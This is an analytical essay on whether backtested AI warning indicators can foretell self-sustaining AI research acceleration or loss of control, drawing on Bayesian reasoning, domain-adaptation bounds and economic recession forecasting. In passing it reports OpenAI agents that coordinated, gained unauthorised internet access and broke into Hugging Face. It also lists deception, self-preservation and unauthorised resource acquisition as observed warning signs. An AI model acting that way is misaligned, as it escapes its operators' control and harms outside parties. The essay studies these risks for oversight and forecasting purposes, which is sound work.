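# What past AI capability jumps can show about AI events that have never happened

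## Testing a warning indicator on the past, and the events missing from the record

An AI warning indicator is a measure whose changes people take as a sign that some development in artificial intelligence is near. It may be the computing power used to train a model, a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), or the share of research work that AI systems do. Governments and AI companies want such indicators because precautions take time to prepare. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions once AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research.

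A backtest, also called retrodiction, checks whether an indicator works by applying it to past events, using only what people knew before each one. AI's recent history contains many sudden gains in ability that could be used for this, but those gains came from human researchers who built larger models and trained them better. People most want warning of AI research that keeps speeding itself up and AI systems that nobody can reliably stop, and the record contains no completed case of either.

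### How a backtest works

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, ran a backtest on a well-known puzzle. As developers scale up language models, pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text) falls smoothly, but scores on some tasks stay at the level of random guessing for a long while and then climb. The researchers chose four benchmarks on which large open models had already made that climb, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then worked only with models that still scored no better than random guessing on them.

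They described the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the guessing level, and A sets how steeply the score climbs once L has dropped below E. The jump sits at E, and the aim is to locate it without looking at any model beyond it. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task itself, makes this possible, because it moves E towards weaker models, and moves it further the more examples a model gets. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the weak models on varying numbers of examples D, fitted the curve E = k(log D)^α + C to the results, and followed the curve back down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. This gave a predicted jump point for models without fine-tuning. On all four benchmarks the prediction fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of the loss) of the true point, and in some cases models with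 a quarter of the necessary training compute were enough to make it. The range is short. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the method cannot forecast the abilities of models that are orders of magnitude larger than the ones in the data.

The distances that Snell and colleagues report can easily be turned into an alarm. Suppose the rule, fixed in advance, is to sound the alarm whenever the predicted jump lies within four times the training compute of today's best model. An alarm followed by a jump within that range is a hit, a jump without an alarm is a miss, and an alarm that no jump follows is a false alarm. We can count hits and misses on the four benchmarks, but we can hardly count false alarms. The researchers picked tasks on which they knew a jump had occurred, so even a rule that sounded the alarm for every task would have caught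 all four jumps.

Freezing the data is also difficult. A researcher can keep the strong models out of the fit, but anyone working in 2024 could already know where the jumps had occurred, and that knowledge may influence which curve they choose. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted six forecasting methods to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. They graded the forecasts by size of error instead of by hits and misses. The best method had a typical error of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight percentage points.

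Even a careful design needs readings that mean the same thing at every date. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an independent preprint, audited a sample of 62 AI systems and found only seven with both a public estimate of training compute and a time horizon from the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR has also revised this measure. Across seven systems with readings on both the old and new versions, Costa found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), which means that a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Anyone who joins the two series end to end will therefore mistake some of the change in the measure for a change in AI.

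### The kind of jump that the record contains

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than the earlier trend implied. Here, a jump is paradigm-internal if human researchers produce it within the prevailing way of building AI systems, for example by scaling up. The climbs that Snell and colleagues studied are paradigm-internal, and so is the step up to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a model to act as an agent. The prediction used only models weaker than GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, and a few summary scores that condense their results on many benchmarks.

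The same paper suggests why such predictions succeed. Earlier work had plotted very few models across an enormous range of sizes, and with so few points a smooth but steep curve looks like a sudden break. With more models in between, the paper could often forecast the climb from models that scored only slightly above chance. If that explanation is right, these backtests passed because the indicator's data already contained faint signs of the jump. The backtests don't show whether the two missing events would also give faint early signs in the same measurements.

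### Two events without a completed case

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the making of more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. Writers use the term inconsistently, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. For some it covers any technology that helps to improve itself, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define four narrower terms:

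- A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies have one, and AI has had one for a long time.
- AI research is automatable when AI systems can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies may still employ the humans.
- Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI progress speeds up even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs have stopped growing.
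- An intelligence explosion, strictly speaking, is a process in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

None of the first three guarantees the next. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion, but his claim leaves out diminishing returns. Suppose that a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms, with outside inputs fixed, raises the flow of new improvements by 0.8%. Doubling efficiency then multiplies the flow by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Because the flow grows less than efficiency does, the growth rate of efficiency falls by 13% and progress slows. If the figure is 1.2% instead, doubling efficiency multiplies the flow by 2.30 and raises the growth rate by 15%. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the elasticity, which is 0.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, exceeds one.

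Acceleration can also continue forever without an explosion. If the flow of improvements equals A log A, the growth rate keeps rising, yet A is finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) places the threshold for a true explosion slightly above functions of this type, and concludes that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore the better target for an indicator, because a process can at least have that property at a given moment. Many writers use "intelligence explosion" more loosely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

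The second missing event is a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Whether it is missing from the record depends on the definition. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a hypothetical state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 sets a stricter condition, that systems are outside *anyone's* control. A system that its operator cannot stop, but that a data centre can switch off, would meet only the first definition. A United States Senate bill of September 2025 is far broader. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, its loss-of-control scenarios include a system that operates beyond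 its intended scope, and cases that fit that wording have already occurred in 2026.

By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and Anthropic reports that they complete 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, however, that the loop of AI improving AI is still below the threshold at which it would sustain itself. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This incident included some steps of a loss of control, but not a lasting inability to stop the system.

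### Three ways in which an event can be new

People call both events unprecedented, but the word covers three different problems for an indicator.

A familiar variable can move outside the range in which a model was tested. Economists' standard model of innovation relates a technology's growth to the amount of research labour behind it, and Chan and colleagues use a version of it to estimate how fast AI progress might accelerate. They warn that researchers have validated such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Automated research could go far beyond that. By Chan and colleagues' figures, OpenAI can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day, and an AI system needs roughly 5 × 10^5 tokens to do a day of one researcher's work. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about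 a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The equation may hold at that scale, but nobody has tested it there.

The relation between an indicator and an outcome can also change while both stay within familiar bounds. For years, a model's training compute was a good guide to its benchmark scores. Then, in 2024, OpenAI's o1 began a line of models that use much more computing power on each answer, so two models with the same training compute can now score very differently. Pimpale and colleagues left the computing used for answers out of their method and warned that their forecasts might be too conservative as a result. A warning indicator based on training compute alone would trigger too late for such models, however well it had worked for earlier ones. This change has already happened, so researchers can at least study how it affected their indicators.

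Loss of control has no past case. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence services to watch for it. They list seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and define warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures fail. By their account, all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed systems. Because level 5 has never occurred, nobody can tell from the record so far whether those signals are early hits or false alarms.

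Reviewers have had to judge the evidence in another way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies of worrying properties in AI systems by their validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure and whether its result holds outside the test. It finds only weak support for the claim that current models have these properties, which it attributes to an immature science of evaluation rather than to low risk. Such grades can show that a test is sound, but not how often a bad result on it precedes a loss of control.

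Self-sustaining acceleration would be new in all three ways. Growth rates would leave their past range, AI systems would take over work that human researchers used to do, and there is no earlier episode for comparison. The first two problems are matters of degree, and data from similar cases can reduce them. More data on past jumps will not solve the third, because none of those jumps was a completed case of self-sustaining acceleration.

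### The sceptical argument

Sarma and colleagues describe the same gap for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It has not arrived, so forecasters have no track record of predicting its arrival. Someone whose probabilities are accurate on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will exceed 90% on MMLU by a given year, may do badly on a distant and vaguely worded question about general intelligence. The RAND report also cites an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

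The report rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals. It rates the continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data) as medium, because that signal assumes that current methods and benchmarks stay in place. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are. They do not measure how well any signal predicts a date, which can't be measured because the outcomes are missing. Language models drafted most of the report's text under human direction and review, but the reasoning on this point is simple enough for a reader to check.

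A sceptic can turn all this into an argument against relying on backtests for the two events:

1. Every AI indicator that has passed a backtest has passed it on paradigm-internal jumps.
2. A passed backtest supports an indicator's next warning only if the process that tied the indicator to past events also produces the next event.
3. Self-sustaining acceleration and loss of control would come out of a different process, in which AI systems do the research and people or AI systems may react to the measurements.
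4. No completed case of either event exists on which anyone could check the indicator, and no other evidence can take the place of such a case.
5. Therefore a passed backtest gives no reason to trust an indicator's warning, or its silence, about either event.

The conclusion is about indicators and doesn't change how likely the events are. People who think self-sustaining acceleration is likely within two years and people who think it impossible can both accept the whole argument. The argument doesn't favour complacency either, because it discredits an indicator that shows no warning as much as one that does.

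Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. Premise 2 is strict. A softer version would say that a backtest supports the next warning *to the extent that* the process stays the same, but this would yield only the softer conclusion that the support is weaker than it looks. Premise 3 is a claim about how AI research and AI systems change, and it could be true of one event and false of the other, or become true gradually as AI systems take over more of the work. The first half of premise 4 is true as long as the events have not happened. The argument depends much more on the second half, because it rules out in advance anything people might learn from general knowledge about past forecasts, from direct measurement of the research loop, or from incidents that stopped partway.

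## How far a passed backtest should change belief about a new kind of event

In the sceptical argument, an indicator's link with past events either transfers to a new kind of event or doesn't. Nobody knows in advance whether it will, but people can estimate the probability and use it to calculate how much an alarm should change their beliefs.

### The calculation

An indicator for ordinary capability jumps has a hit rate, h, which is the share of past jumps before which it sounded an alarm. It also has a false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of comparable periods with no jump ahead in which it sounded one. If h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, an alarm is four times as probable when a jump is coming as when none is. This ratio, h/f, is the alarm's likelihood ratio.

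We also need a prior, the probability of the event before anyone reads the indicator. If it is 5%, the odds are 5 to 95. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, here 4, which gives 20 to 95, or a probability of about 17%. These inputs and those in the indicator examples below are invented to show how the quantities depend on one another, not to estimate the risk from any real AI system.

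For a new kind of event, the calculation must also include t, the probability that the indicator's link transfers from past jumps to that event. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* describes how an archaeologist might check a technique for dating artefacts by trying it on pieces with their dates chiselled into them. This helps if the dated pieces are "roughly of the same nature" as the undated one. A backtest is the same kind of check, but past jumps may be too different from self-sustaining acceleration or loss of control for it to help.

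Bovens and Hartmann model a wholly unreliable instrument as a randomiser, which gives a positive report equally often whether the thing it tests for is true or false. An indicator whose link fails to transfer can be modelled in the same way: its alarm is as likely with the event as without it. If that likelihood equals the old false-alarm rate, the chance of an alarm before the new event is

t·h + (1 − t)·f

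With t = 0.3, this comes to 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. The chance of an alarm when no event is coming is still 0.2, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.9 and the alarm raises the probability from 5% to about 9%.

The likelihood ratio can also be written as 1 + t(h/f − 1), so the amount above 1 is proportional to t. At t = 0 the ratio is 1 and the alarm should not change belief, as the sceptic concludes, but this requires transfer to be impossible. Someone who thinks transfer is merely unlikely should still change their belief a little when the alarm sounds.

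| Probability of transfer, t | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 12.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 17.4% | 1.3% |

### Silence

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. With full transfer, the chance of no alarm is 0.2 if the event is coming and 0.8 if it isn't, so seeing no alarm divides the odds by four and lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.3%. With t = 0.3, the chance of no alarm before the event is 0.62, so seeing no alarm multiplies the odds by 0.62/0.8, or 0.775, and the probability falls only to about 3.9%. If t is actually 0.3, a planner who assumes full transfer will overstate the risk by a factor of about two after an alarm and understate it by a factor of about three when there is none.

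The gap widens as the indicator gets better. If the indicator catches every past jump (h = 1), it can be silent before the new event only if the link has failed, and silence multiplies the odds by 1 − t. No backtest can push that factor lower, so with t = 0.3 and a prior of 5%, silence can't bring the probability below about 3.6%. Alarms have no such limit. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 20%, an alarm from this perfect indicator would have a likelihood ratio of about 31 even at t = 0.3, and would raise the probability from 5% to about 62%.

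Even a tiny doubt about transfer can greatly weaken the evidence from silence. If h = 0.999 and f = 0.2, silence lowers the probability of the event to about 1 in 15,000 with full transfer. With a one per cent doubt (t = 0.99), silence lowers it only to about 1 in 1,700, which is nine times as high. The same doubt lowers the probability after an alarm from 20.8% to 20.7%.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the general form of this problem. A calculation that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion is right only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. The paper notes that this correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities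 but can swamp very small ones. A reassuring indicator produces very small probabilities, so the correction can swamp those too.

Adding more indicators may not help much, and it is easy to read too much into their silence. Suppose five indicators, each with h = 0.8, f = 0.2 and t = 0.3, are all silent. If each link transfers or fails independently of the others, their silence lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.5%. But all five passed on the same past jumps, and automated research might break all five links at once. If they share a single chance of transfer, and otherwise err independently, the probability falls only to about 3.6%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to move together.

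### More tests of the same kind

When a backtest gives a weak result, collecting more past jumps can make the estimated hit rate more precise. Eight hits in ten jumps give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 94%, while eighty hits in a hundred narrow it to roughly 71% to 87%. Tests on periods without a jump make the estimate of f more precise in the same way, but they require a record of such periods, which the acceleration of AI progress in 2024 partly makes possible.

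None of this is much evidence about t. An indicator that will fail once AI systems do the research works well while humans do it, so it would have passed the same tests. A pass that was equally likely whether or not the indicator will fail is no evidence that it will keep working. Extra tests help a little, because they weed out indicators that matched past jumps only by coincidence and so wouldn't work for new events either. Tests across earlier changes in how developers build AI systems can help more, because they provide evidence about whether links survive such changes.

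In the example, even a perfect hit rate would raise the probability after an alarm only from 9.1% to 10.4%. Doubling t to 0.6 would raise it to 12.8%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to f = 0.05 would have a larger effect, raising it to about 22%. This holds only if false alarms remain rare under the new conditions, and the old tests didn't examine that either.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows that a large sample can hide a transfer problem. It tests classifiers that try to recognise malicious prompts, meaning text written to make a language model misbehave. The score is the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One classifier scored 0.997 on fresh prompts from the six datasets it was trained on, the largest of which supplied more than 27,000. When the test left a whole dataset out of training and used it as the unfamiliar case, the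 score was 0.912, and the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. That is still far better than chance, but only a test on an unfamiliar source could show it, and no such source exists for the two missing events.

Jackson and colleagues describe AI risk models in general as having the same lack of outcomes to check against. Participants in the workshop behind their paper suggested partial substitutes, including sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result for a range of inputs. The table above is a small example, which can show how much the result depends on t but doesn't help choose t.

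### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume, among other things, that whether the link transfers is independent of whether the event is coming. Bovens and Hartmann start from the same assumption and show that when it is dropped, extra support for an instrument can sometimes leave a hypothesis *less* probable after a positive report than it would otherwise have been. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because the change that brings about self-sustaining acceleration might also break the indicator. Someone may think a benchmark has a 60% chance of keeping its meaning over the next two years, but only a 30% chance if research is about to sustain its own acceleration. The right value for t is then 30%, because t enters the formula only in the case where the event is coming.

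Another assumption is that an indicator with a broken link keeps sounding alarms at the old rate f. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) criticises the randomiser model and instead treats unreliable sources as systematically biased. For indicators, the direction of that bias matters. Suppose a broken indicator always stays silent, perhaps because its benchmark has reached the top of its scale. Any alarm must then come from a working indicator. With t = 0.3, an alarm still raises the probability to 17%, but silence lowers it only to 4.1%. If a broken indicator is instead always on, for instance because its threshold was passed long ago, an alarm raises the probability only to 6.1%, while silence lowers it to 1.3%. It is therefore useful to ask how an indicator would break, as well as how likely it is to break.

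*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that a broken instrument gives irrelevant information in both of its models. An indicator could also be worse than irrelevant. Suppose that surges in the hiring of human researchers have preceded past jumps, and that someone uses hiring as an indicator of self-sustaining acceleration. As AI systems take over the research, companies may need fewer people. If so, hiring would slow down just before the event and stay high in futures where the event isn't coming. If the chance of an alarm is 5% before the event and still 20% otherwise, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.25, and an alarm should lower the probability of the event from 5% to 1.3%. A planner who trusts the old hit rate would raise it to 17%. If there is no alarm, the probability should rise slightly, to 5.9%, but the same planner would lower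 it to 1.3%.

In practice the planner wouldn't know whether the link had transferred or reversed. If those are the only two possibilities, the chance of an alarm before the event is 0.8t + 0.05(1 − t). At t = 0.3 an alarm raises the probability of the event from 5% to only 6.7%, compared with 9.1% if a failed link produces only noise. At t = 0.2 an alarm leaves the probability at 5%, and at lower values of t an alarm reduces it.

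### The matching result in machine-learning theory

Machine-learning researchers face the same question whenever they train a classifier on one kind of data and use it on another. A spam filter trained on one group's email, for example, has to work for a new user with different email. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly this can go. They call each setting a domain, meaning a distribution of cases together with a rule that gives the correct label for each case. For any classifier from a chosen class, leaving aside a term for sampling error,

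error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½d + λ

The error in the old domain is the share of old cases that the classifier gets wrong. An indicator with h = 0.8 and f = 0.2 has an error of 20%, because it misses 20% of jumps and gives false alarms in 20% of quiet periods. A backtest measures this term, and more backtests of the same kind measure it more accurately.

The distance d describes how different the cases look in the two domains. Any two classifiers from the class disagree on some fraction of the old cases and some fraction of the new ones, and ½d is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. Estimating d doesn't require correct labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training another classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and the more easily it succeeds, the larger the distance. For an AI indicator, this still requires readings from the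 new conditions, so nobody can measure the distance before AI systems have begun to take over the research.

The last term, λ, is the error of the best single classifier for both domains, summed over the old domain and the new one. If λ is large, no single classifier works well in both. Estimating λ requires labelled cases from the new domain, which here are readings marked by whether a self-sustaining acceleration followed. Ben-David and colleagues remark that with enough of these cases, nobody would need to adapt an old classifier. Similarly, the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* leaves out criterion validity, the check of a test against an established standard, because no such standard exists for the properties it examines.

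The proof compares the classifier with that best shared rule. In the new domain, the classifier's error is at most the shared rule's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than in the old domain, where it is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the shared rule's errors in the two domains.

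The probability t combines two of the problems described earlier, which the bound separates. Readings outside the tested range increase d, while a changed relation between indicator and outcome can increase λ. If only the relation changes, d may be small and λ large, so checking that the new readings look normal would be falsely reassuring. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds similar terms throughout this family of bounds, and notes that estimating the λ term usually requires some labelled data from the new domain.

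The theorem also assumes many independent cases from each domain, whereas self-sustaining acceleration might happen only once. The theorem is therefore better for identifying which conditions must hold than for calculating with AI numbers.

Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how to combine old and new cases when both are available. For values close to those of their own experiment, once there were about 3,130 labelled new cases, it was best to ignore the old data, even if there was an infinite amount of it. This is because old data from a different domain can reduce error only to a certain level, however much of it there is. With no labelled new cases, their formula puts all the weight on the old data. A backtest may therefore be the best available way to choose between AI indicators, even if the chosen one gives no guarantee.

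### What an upper bound does not prove

A large bound means only that the theorem can't rule out a classifier failing in a distant domain. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon product reviews to recognise whether a review is positive, then applied them to reviews of clothing. For classifiers trained on reviews of books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed more errors than tossing a coin would produce. They say these values aren't a substitute for the true error. The bound was still useful for comparing sources, because classifiers trained on more distant sources did make more errors.

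Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on familiar and unfamiliar data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that did better on the familiar data generally did better on the unfamiliar data too. This correlation was stronger than existing theory would suggest, though it was weaker in some cases, such as one set of tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the correlation can reverse when the data contain wrong labels and the models can pick up many irrelevant features. The models that score best on familiar data may then do worst on unfamiliar data. Someone who tries hundreds of indicators on a short, noisy record of AI jumps and keeps the one with the best score runs the same risk.

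These studies compare the rankings of many models under changes where researchers had the correct answers. They give us reason to doubt that transfer usually fails, but we can't use them to set a value of t for an AI system that improves its successors.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains a proven limit on learning from old data that contain no cases like the new ones. Two new problems can agree with every old case and still have opposite correct answers, so no method that learns only from the old data can guarantee low error on both. For instance, the same record of past jumps could precede a future in which a certain share of AI-led research is followed by self-sustaining acceleration, or one in which that share is followed by a slowdown. An indicator could still turn out to be right about the future that arrives, but we can't tell from a longer list of past jumps which future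 that will be.

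## Economic warning models that met a crisis of a new kind

Economists have several times built warning models on past crises and then faced a crisis with a different cause. Unlike AI forecasters, they could check afterwards what the models had predicted. These cases show how an indicator's link can fail to transfer to a new kind of crisis, and whether a good record helps identify the links that will last. They can't provide a value for AI of t, the probability that such a link transfers.

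### Three kinds of structural break

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so that relations estimated before it no longer hold. Clements and Hendry, in *Forecasting with Breaks*, treat it as a permanent change in a model's parameters, the fixed numbers in its equations. Suppose a forecaster predicts economic growth with

growth = m + b × (x − x̄)

where m is average growth, x is an indicator, x̄ is the indicator's past average, and b is the change in growth that goes with a one-point rise in x. Three kinds of break are possible:

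- The level shifts if m changes, for example from 3% to 0%. Forecasting researchers call this a location shift.
- The relation between the variables changes if b does.
- The slope changes if a quantity with a trend starts to grow at a different rate, such as a score that used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 15.

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) argues that structural breaks, especially location shifts, cause forecast failure, while a badly specified model rarely does by itself. Such a model was just as wrong in the past, so its usual margin of error already allows for the errors it makes.

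An invented example shows why the level matters so much. Let m be 3 and b be 0.5, and let x alternate between one point above and one point below its average. The model then forecasts growth of 3.5% and 2.5%. If b doubles, growth is 4% and 2%, so the forecasts miss by half a point in alternating directions and the errors cancel out. If m instead falls to 0, growth is 0.5% and −0.5%, and every forecast is three points too high. The average squared error is 0.25 in the first case and 9 in the second. Whatever the numbers, a change in m affects every forecast error in full, while the effect of a change in b is proportional to the distance of x from its average.

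Many economic models also assume that growth returns to its old average. If growth drops from an average of 3% to 0% and stays there, a model that assumes half of the gap closes each period will keep forecasting 1.5% until someone re-estimates it. A crude rule that next period's growth will equal this period's fails to predict the drop, missing by three points, but is correct in every period after that.

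In the example, the other two kinds of break look milder than they may be for AI. If x settles four points above its average, a doubled b makes every forecast two points too low. With a trend, the forecast error grows over time. A score that rises by 15 points a year instead of 10 is 5 points above the forecast after one year and 15 after three, while the error from a single jump of 5 points stays at 5. Most AI indicators have trends, and the acceleration of AI progress in 2024 was a change in slope.

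### A recession index and the downturn of 1990

In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1993) test their own model of the American economy. They had fitted it to monthly data from January 1959 to September 1988, using seven leading indicators chosen from a short list of 55. Three of the seven were interest-rate measures, and the others included building permits and unfilled factory orders. Each month the model forecast the growth of an index of overall activity over the next six months. It also simulated thousands of possible paths for the economy and counted how many were in recession six months ahead. A recession meant, roughly, growth below a threshold for six months in a row or for seven months out of nine.

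The model looked excellent on the data used to build it. Stock and Watson's counts cover 330 months, including 49 recession months. The forecast probability of recession was 75% or more ahead of 25 of those 49 months, and ahead of only 7 of the other 281. If we treat this as an alarm, the hit rate is 51%, the false-alarm rate is 2.5% and the likelihood ratio is about 20. When the forecast probability was below 25%, the chance of a recession was 1.6%, compared with 15% across all months. Stock and Watson warned that choosing seven indicators from so many makes a model likely to match accidents in the data. They also noted that the sample held few turning points, so the 49 recession months amount to far fewer than 49 independent tests.

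The model then passed a live test. From October 1988 to April 1990 its errors were about half as large as on the old data, and it correctly forecast both a slowdown in early 1989 and the growth that followed. In July 1990 the economy entered a recession, yet the model's six-month-ahead probability of recession stayed below 20% throughout. In August it forecast growth of 3.6% a year, but over the following six months activity fell at a rate of 7.3%. The lack of a warning just before the recession should have left a 1.6% chance of one. With t = 0.3, the value used in the earlier examples, the same lack of warning would have lowered the chance only from 15% to about 11%.

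Stock and Watson looked for the cause of the poor forecasts by changing one part of the model at a time. Using revised data changed the forecasts by less than 0.4 points in most months. Other definitions of a recession hardly changed the probabilities, and simpler versions with far fewer parameters did about as badly. They concluded that the choice of indicators had caused the poor forecasts.

The interest-rate measures show how this happened. In the month before the recessions that began in 1973, 1980 and 1981, the yield on ten-year government bonds was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points below the yield on one-year bonds. This is typical when a central bank raises short-term rates to fight inflation. But in July 1990 the ten-year yield was 0.38 points above the one-year yield. The 1990 recession followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a jump in oil prices and a sharp fall in consumer spending, so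 an indicator of tight money had little to detect.

Stock and Watson tracked a second index without financial indicators. The table shows typical forecast errors in percentage points of annual growth, grouped by the date of the forecast. It also includes the errors of a forecast that never changes.

| Forecast | 1962 to September 1988 | October 1988 to April 1990 | May to August 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
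| Constant growth | 4.38 | 1.75 | 7.61 |
| Main index | 2.76 | 1.39 | 7.62 |
| Index without financial indicators | 3.80 | 1.57 | 5.24 |

Anyone who chose between the two indexes by their record, including the nineteen months of live forecasts, would have picked the one that did worse when the recession came. In those last four months the main index did no better than a constant forecast. By April 1991 it was forecasting well again, so 1990 doesn't fit the strict definition of a structural break as a lasting change. A recession with an unfamiliar cause was enough to make the model fail, even though the old relations seemed to return afterwards.

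### The recession of 2001

A few of the 45 indicators that Stock and Watson examined had pointed to a sharp contraction in 1990, so an obvious fix was to rely on those next time. *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* (Stock and Watson, 2003) shows how well that would have worked. Stock and Watson tested 37 indicators one by one instead of using their old index. With each indicator, they forecast growth two and four quarters ahead, using equations estimated only on data from before the forecast date. They then divided the squared forecast errors for 1999–2002 by those of a benchmark that predicts growth from its own past, so a ratio below 1 means that the indicator improved the forecast.

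| Indicator | Signal before the 1990 recession | Error ratio around 2001, two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term minus short-term interest rates | No | 0.86 |
| Stock prices | Yes | 0.83 |
| Oil prices | Yes | 1.13 |
| Building permits | Yes | 1.30 |
| Consumer expectations | Yes | 1.96 |

The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which had failed as an indicator in 1990, was useful again in the 2001 recession. Building permits and consumer expectations made forecasts worse, because the recession began with cuts in business investment while consumers kept spending. Stock prices helped in both recessions, but Stock and Watson judge them unreliable over the 1980s and 1990s as a whole. Even the better indicators predicted slower growth, not a recession. Professional forecasters did no better. In late 2000 they put the chance that output would fall in the next quarter at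 11%, and it fell.

Averaging the forecasts from all 37 indicators reduced the squared error by 5% at two quarters and 6% at four. When Stock and Watson gave more weight to the indicators with the best recent records, the reductions were only 3% and 2%. The differences are small and come from one episode, but they don't support the idea that past accuracy shows which indicator to trust in the next recession.

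*The 2001 US recession* (2004), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reported more favourable results. It tested several ways of turning indicators into recession warnings, including Stock and Watson's own recession indexes. Models that used the composite index of leading indicators, a long-established combination of such series, did particularly well, even with the data available at the time. The two papers tested different abilities, and a model can give a timely recession warning while being far off on the growth rate. An AI indicator might likewise be good enough for an alarm but poor at measuring the speed of progress.

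### Currency crises in Asia

In 1997 several Asian currencies collapsed. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested how well someone in late 1996 could have predicted the crisis using three warning models proposed before 1997. Two of the models gave no useful forecasts. The third was "somewhat informative though still not reliable". Modifying it improved the forecasts, but Berg and Pattillo made those changes after the crisis, when knowing the outcome could influence which changes seemed plausible.

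In an earlier version, Pattillo and Berg (1998) sound more hopeful. They call the results "mixed but somewhat encouraging" and say one model was useful compared with a naive benchmark. Both descriptions can be true of the same forecasts. Suppose one country in ten suffers a crisis in a given period, and three in ten do after an alarm. The risk is three times as high after an alarm, which is valuable to know, but seven out of ten alarms are still false. Whether such a model counts as a success depends on how costly it is to respond to a false alarm.

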